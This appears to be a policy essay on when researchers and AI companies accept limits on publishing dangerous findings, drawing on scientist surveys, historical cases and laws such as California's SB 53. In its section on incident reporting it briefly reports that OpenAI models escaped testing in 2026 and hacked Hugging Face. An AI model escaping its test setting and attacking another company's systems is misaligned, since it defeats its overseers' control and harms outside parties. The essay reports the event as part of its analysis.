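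The survey gives only weak support to the idea that researchers accept restrictions because they believe in the hazard. In the full results, published by the National Academies, support for restricting publication had a correlation of only 0.16 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) with the belief that journal articles could teach someone with college-level training to make a harmful biological agent. The committee behind the survey suggested that even respondents who believed in the danger may have doubted that restrictions would work.

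Researchers were more willing to restrict themselves. Of the 1,744 who answered a question about their own behaviour, 15% had changed their research or how they communicated it because they feared terrorists might misuse it. Among those who considered their work dual-use, the figure was 38%. This group was slightly less supportive than others of compulsory restrictions on publication. People who worried about the subject may have been more likely to answer the survey, so these figures could be too high for life scientists in general.

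Some respondents also raised the possibility of outside control. One wrote that if scientists did not regulate themselves and something went wrong, "the government is going to forcibly do it".

Journals have rarely tested how authors would respond to restrictions. By 2008 the American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for its journals, and authors had modified only four because of dual-use concerns. Two more did not appear because their authors refused to give full methods, and the society thought withholding them would undermine science. Holtcamp describes a later survey in which only 7.7% of 155 life sciences journals had a written policy on dual-use papers.

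Interviews suggest that scientists can value freedom and still accept rules. For *Life scientists’ views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, Engel-Glatter and Ienca interviewed researchers in Switzerland after the H5N1 dispute. All the interviewees believed in freedom of research, and a majority supported some form of regulation, but few had thought about whether their own work could be misused.

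More recent studies help explain why good intentions may not lead to restraint. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) analysed answers that 127 life scientists at one American university gave in early 2022. Each question went to only part of the sample. Of those asked about publishing information that others could misuse, 93% at least slightly agreed that they were unofficially responsible for considering this risk. But only 7% had received formal training on it, and most non-faculty participants had never or almost never considered it in their own laboratory's work.

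The timing of a request matters too. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the burden of dealing with information risks at 2.4 during project design and 3.3 during write-up. Most also thought career pressures either discouraged scientists from considering risks or had no effect. This fits the model, since a finished paper represents months of work and a claim to credit, which makes L larger. It also supports the biosecurity board's 2012 advice to raise security questions before experiments begin.

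Researchers also want to help write the rules. *Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) reports on 20 interviews from mid-2024, 19 of them with academic virologists. When asked whether any experiments should be off-limits on a computer, the interviewees almost always rejected a fixed list. A few thought only selected people should have access to some experiments. The interviewees overwhelmingly wanted experts in virology and AI to help develop policy, preferably from the first draft.

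Controlled access may therefore be easier to accept than a publication ban. *Know your scientist* (2026) argues that researchers will tolerate restrictions on AI tools that could help design dangerous pathogens if they need to make only a single request through their institution to get access. The article cites no survey to support this. The 2007 results are consistent with it, since more than twice as many respondents supported tighter access to biological agents as supported restrictions on publication.

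### What machine learning researchers say

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, and 524 answered at least some of the questions.

Of the survey's respondents, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that research institutions "should practice pre-publication review". The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. It had no question about letting an employer or a government veto a paper, so the 59% who agreed may have been supporting something closer to advice from colleagues than to Breit's committee.

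When Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019, 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Publishing a paper while keeping the weights private was therefore already close to what many researchers found acceptable. The survey found no significant difference between university and industry researchers.

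Researchers who were more familiar with AI safety, or who thought it deserved more priority, were more likely to support prepublication review. Belief in the hazard may therefore matter more among machine learning researchers than it did among the life scientists, though review is also a milder measure than restricting publication.

The survey also supports the idea that a trusted convener matters. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents rated their trust in scientific associations to shape AI in the public interest above 2. Respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the American military at 0.73, while a sample of the American public rated theirs at 1.56. Researchers might therefore object to a military agency's review even if they would accept the same review from a scientific society.

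Scientific bodies can also lose researchers' support if their restrictions go beyond security. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, a 2019 article, cites polls in which most researchers opposed letting editors reject papers over reviewers' doubts that the findings were socially acceptable. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the two conferences in the survey, rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers.

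Evidence on more recent opinion is poor. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a poll in which AI experts were split on banning future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. The paper does not describe the sample, so the poll shows little more than that experts disagree. The other studies all collected their answers before 2025, so they predate Claude Mythos and the cryptographic findings of 2026, either of which could have changed researchers' minds.

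### The limits of famous cases

The surveys cover hundreds of people, but the historical comparison uses only seven cases. These are not fully independent, because two concern fission in successive years and two concern the same influenza research. Seven conditions that can each be present or absent allow 128 combinations, so several explanations can fit the cases equally well. The conditions also come partly from studying these same cases, so the good fit of some of them is weaker evidence.

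Close matches are hard to find even for a single form of restriction. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* looks for cases in which scientists called for a moratorium on their own research until they could meet to discuss it. It identifies at least two, along with several other possible cases.

People also tend to study cases that are already famous. *New report* (MIRI, 2015) explains that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, investigated Szilard to check others' claims that he foresaw nuclear weapons and successfully reduced the danger. Grace, who did that research, also studied the other obvious example in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). Checking famous stories corrects errors in them but does not add forgotten cases.

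The effect of this selection is hard to predict. Famous cases may exaggerate conflict, since reporters don't cover quiet agreements between laboratories. They may also exaggerate success, because few people remember appeals that everyone ignored. Dangers that nobody notices are never recorded. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that many studies have found few scientists aware that others could misuse their work, although oversight often depends on scientists to report such risks.

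Chance also played a part in the famous cases. If Szilard had sent Joliot his promised cable in February 1939, the French might have waited and the plan might have succeeded. Ord (2022), who drew lessons for AI from the history of the atomic bomb, warned that a similar development might turn out differently a second time. He recommended using that history for hints about dangers and strategies, not as an exact guide.

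Successful secrecy is the hardest kind to study because it leaves little evidence. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, never held a security clearance, and in a passage quoted by Inference he acknowledged that this "no doubt leaves many additional gaps in the story". Self-censorship may leave no documents at all, even secret ones.

Specialists can underestimate how many researchers act on security concerns. At a biosecurity forum in Budapest in March 2008, 59 people guessed how many American life scientists had acted to protect dual-use research, and 43 of them guessed fewer than ten. In the 2007 survey of life scientists, 260 said they had changed something, including 24 who had decided against submitting a manuscript to a journal.

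## What the record predicts for AI labs

Earlier researchers more readily accepted restrictions that were narrow, temporary, and set by someone they trusted. AI labs may not follow that pattern, because the leading ones are companies that own what their researchers find and can profit from keeping it secret.

### The argument from earlier fields

The inference from past cases to AI labs has four premises:

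1. Researchers in earlier fields usually accepted narrow, temporary restrictions on dangerous work and more often rejected restrictions with no end date.
2. AI labs produce results that are dangerous in a similar way.
3. The people who decide what AI labs publish have similar reasons to publish or withhold.
4. A lab that withholds a result can keep it from others for long enough to matter.

If all four hold, labs will withhold a small set of dangerous results for a limited time and publish the rest.

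The first premise rests on only seven cases. The second is true of some results. The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 resemble the fission measurements, because someone who learned the method might be able to do harm with it. A cheaper way to train models, by contrast, is dangerous only indirectly, through what people later build with it.

The third premise fails because managers decide whether an AI lab publishes, whereas in most of the earlier cases the authors decided and lost credit if they stayed silent. The simple model of withholding shows how much this matters. An academic group that gains a little if everyone withholds (B = 0.5) and loses more if another group publishes (L = 1) should withhold only if the chance that all the others withhold exceeds L/(B + L), or 0.67.

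Now suppose that keeping a method from rivals is worth 1 to a company, which raises B to 1.5. The company lives on sales rather than credit, so let L fall to 0.25. The threshold becomes:

0.25/(1.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.14

If each rival is 80% likely to withhold, the company does better to withhold even with eight rivals, whereas the academic group should publish once there are two. Even for a harmless method, where B is 1 from commercial value alone, the threshold is only 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company may withhold a method without believing it is dangerous.

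### Control inside a lab and outside it

The fourth premise depends on who has to cooperate. Szilard needed the cooperation of laboratories in four countries, while a handful of American companies now build most of the strongest models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that five of these companies have agreed to let a federal centre test models before release: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Officials who want a restriction therefore know which companies to approach.

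Employment contracts let a company keep a result secret without persuading the researchers who found it, so their silence is poor evidence that they accept the restriction. Each closed model also has one owner, who can cut off a user's access.

Keeping a result from people outside the company is much harder. Rivals are often only months behind, and some of them publish their models' weights. In 1939 only a few laboratories could measure the neutrons from fission, but anyone with a good enough model could find the same result as an AI lab, and each new release increases the number of people who have one. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

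Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), described the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread between AI developers. A contract can forbid departing researchers to take files, but they will still remember which approaches failed.

No single authority covers the field, either. The American export directive of June 2026 took Anthropic's models offline but did not stop Z.ai in China from releasing GLM-5.3 two months later. AI researchers often post their own papers online before a conference accepts or rejects them, so no editor has the power that John Tate had over American physics in 1940.

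The fourth premise therefore holds only for a while. A lab can silence its own staff fairly easily but has little control over how long a result stays secret.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Three documents from 2017 and 2018 show how well people foresaw this. One is Bostrom's paper, and another is OpenAI's charter, which Clark (2018) called "recently published" in testimony to Congress for the company that April. The third is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues (2018) asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some AI findings for security reasons.

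| Source | Forecast, proposal or argument | By December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and security concerns will reduce its publishing | It disclosed much less about its main models, citing competition as well as safety | Right direction, incomplete cause |
| OpenAI | Sharing safety, policy and standards research will matter more | Long safety documents were common, though some came late | Mostly right |
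| Brundage and colleagues | Limits on access to powerful AI will increase | Anthropic and OpenAI reserved some models for vetted users | Right |
| Brundage and colleagues | Labs could let customers use a system without giving them its technical details | This was the usual way to sell the strongest models | In wide use |
| Brundage and colleagues | Labs could share risky work with trusted organisations only | Project Glasswing did this with a model | In use |
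| Brundage and colleagues | Researchers could assess risks before publishing | Some companies reviewed papers internally, for mixed reasons | Partly in use |
| Bostrom | A project could start open and close later | OpenAI did so | Borne out |
| Bostrom | Openness makes the race between developers closer | Leading labs closed, but rivals stayed months behind | Unclear |

OpenAI said in its charter that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This forecast did not mention competition, which OpenAI later gave as one reason for withholding the details of GPT-4. The forecast was partly a plan, since OpenAI could make it come true by publishing less. Willison found that, in the same year as the charter, OpenAI dropped from its mission statement the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

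OpenAI has since left room for further limits. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* quotes OpenAI's 2026 principles as allowing for periods when the company must "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

Brundage and colleagues made the most accurate forecast, though some of them were in a position to make it come true. Dario Amodei, one of the group, was at OpenAI at the time and was running Anthropic when it restricted Mythos. They doubted that limiting the spread of code could fully prevent misuse, because some people would not comply and capable attackers could steal the code. Schrottenloher's quantum circuits bear out their doubt about compliance.

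They also warned labs not to cite misuse "as an excuse" when the real motive was competition, and wanted anyone who restricted research to explain why in public. Companies have only partly followed this advice. They usually give reasons, but often mixed ones.

Bostrom's analysis was tentative and gave no dates. He worried that openness would leave several developers so close together that none could pause without falling behind. If making a working advanced system safe took another six months, a careful team might lose its lead to a careless one. Secrecy has not yet given any lab a secure lead, but the race might have been even closer if the labs had published more.

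He also saw that a lab could benefit from openness early on and close later. But a policy it could reverse would not convince anyone that it would share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI's history fits this well.

He also argued that if developers were open about what their systems could do, governments would find it easier to see when to take control. In April 2026 Anthropic publicised what Mythos could do to software. CSIS reports that the White House then considered requiring developers to submit such models for review before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme in June. The export directive followed that same month. Labs therefore have a new reason to disclose less about their next models, unless the law requires them to disclose more.

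### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the clearest American example. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law's main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

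Such a company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. Google's delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would probably break this rule today if the model was large enough to be covered. But the law does not require companies to publish how they trained a model.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, in as much detail as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. Because trade secrets qualify, a company does not have to show that publication would be dangerous. The required justification helps outsiders apply the tests of motive, although a vague sentence may be enough to meet the requirement.

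The largest developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Legislators have chosen the same compromise that Anthropic and OpenAI chose for their cryptographic findings, which is to tell officials but not the public.

The duty to report incidents has a large gap. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not apply. This is probably because its definition of a "critical safety incident" covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their own developer in certain ways, but not an ordinary break-in at another company. *OpenAI asks California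 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to toughen it.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois requires outside evaluation, which California leaves optional.

Developers can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice, but *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also comply in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Those who sign it publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

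CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that all nine call for developers to publish a safety framework, often in redacted form. It also found that the strictest American bills had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had become law. These laws therefore do more to keep companies from cutting back their disclosures than to make the leading ones disclose anything new.

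Even that effect may weaken. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that SB 53 had no good way to stay up to date. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) was more favourable, valuing the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but it held that California still had to make sure it heard enough about serious incidents. Several of its contributors have since changed jobs, and the group now includes people at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports.

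Congress could also replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override them for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The effect on openness would depend on whether the final law included its own disclosure duties.

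### Predictions to the end of 2028

The percentages below are rough judgements, not calculations from the seven cases. "The three labs" are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Subject | Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability methods | None of the three labs will publish enough for a rival to repeat the training of its strongest model | 90% | One of them publishes such an account while the model is still its best |
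| Safety research | All three will keep publishing it, but will redact evidence that shows how to build better models faster | 80% | One of them largely stops, or publishes such evidence in full |
| Dangerous findings | A lab that finds a serious weakness with no quick repair will tell a government first and set no public date for releasing the method | 80% | A lab publishes the method at once, or commits to a date |
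| Dangerous findings | Outsiders will publish at least one important method that a lab has withheld as dangerous | 65% | No such publication appears |
| Model weights | The three labs will keep the weights of their strongest models private | 95% | One of them releases those weights |
| Model weights | Another developer will still be releasing weights less than a year behind the best public closed models | 75% | The lag passes a year, or the leading open developers stop |

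The prediction about capability methods rests on their commercial value, so it would hold even if nobody thought the methods dangerous. The most relevant condition for acceptance is the protection of careers, and a salary can make up for some lost credit. Bostrom thought that the wish to recruit talented researchers, who want to show their skill, would push companies towards openness. That pressure is real, but it didn't prevent DeepMind's embargo.

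Safety research is different because each lab's precautions benefit everyone, and the law now requires some disclosure. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it does not reveal too much else. That condition is becoming harder to meet. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment mattered for judging safety but could also have helped competitors, and more safety evidence will be like this as AI does more of the research. The prediction concerns only what labs publish, so it could come true even if a lab suppressed an embarrassing result.

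Two conditions favor secrecy about dangerous findings: belief in the hazard, and fear that the government will impose harsher restrictions. The NSA's reported proposals make that fear reasonable. The historical record suggests that secrecy with no end date is fragile, but a lab's employees cannot easily refuse it as Joliot refused Szilard's request. It is more likely to fail because somebody outside the lab finds the same thing, as happened with Google's circuits after two months. This prediction is less certain because outsiders might also stay silent or tell only their own government, and then nobody else would know that the secret was out.

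What happens to weights depends on how many capable groups there are and how many countries they work in. The three labs have reason to keep their weights private because they earn money from hosted models and can monitor their use. Developers trying to catch up have less to lose by releasing theirs. Based on the record, those developers will probably accept short delays with a fixed end, like Z.ai's two weeks, more readily than a ban. A Chinese government order or a disastrous attack using an open-weight model could change this quickly.

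### The case for commercial rivalry

A sceptic could accept most of these predictions and still think we don't need the history of fission and influenza to make them. On this view, AI companies keep secrets for the same reason other companies do, and talk of danger makes the secrecy sound better.

Much of the evidence fits a commercial explanation for secrecy. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* describes how OpenAI set out to make its findings public and royalty-free, then created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. Secrecy increased as investment grew, and it is greatest for training methods, where rivals would gain most from disclosure, and least for safety research, which can reassure customers.

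Rivalry can even explain open weights. Bostrom pointed out that a software firm may give its product away to increase demand for services it is well placed to sell. A company that is behind may gain more from having many users than from guarding a second-best model.

The sceptic is right about capability methods, and probably mostly right about weights. A year before it created the subsidiary, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected to publish less, so the chronology is less decisive than it looks. But OpenAI also wrote there that it would need "substantial resources", so it may already have had investors in mind.

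The sceptic has a harder time explaining why labs withhold dangerous findings. Anthropic and OpenAI had little commercial reason to hide the cryptographic weaknesses, and Anthropic gave Google, a competitor, early access to Mythos. The sceptic can answer that restraint improves a company's reputation and keeps regulators away. But fear of regulators also influenced the cryptographers of 1981 and the influenza researchers of 2012, so the historical and commercial explanations overlap here.

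Rivalry is also a poor predictor of how long a secret lasts once a lab has decided to keep it. The physicists' failure in 1939 and Google's in 2026 are better guides to that than a theory of profit.

The best way to test the two views would be to see how labs handle dangerous findings that have no commercial value and that no government knows about. If labs regularly published such findings in full, concern about security would explain very little of their behaviour. If they withheld them, outsiders would probably never find out, so the public evidence is likely to favour the sceptic's view more than it should.
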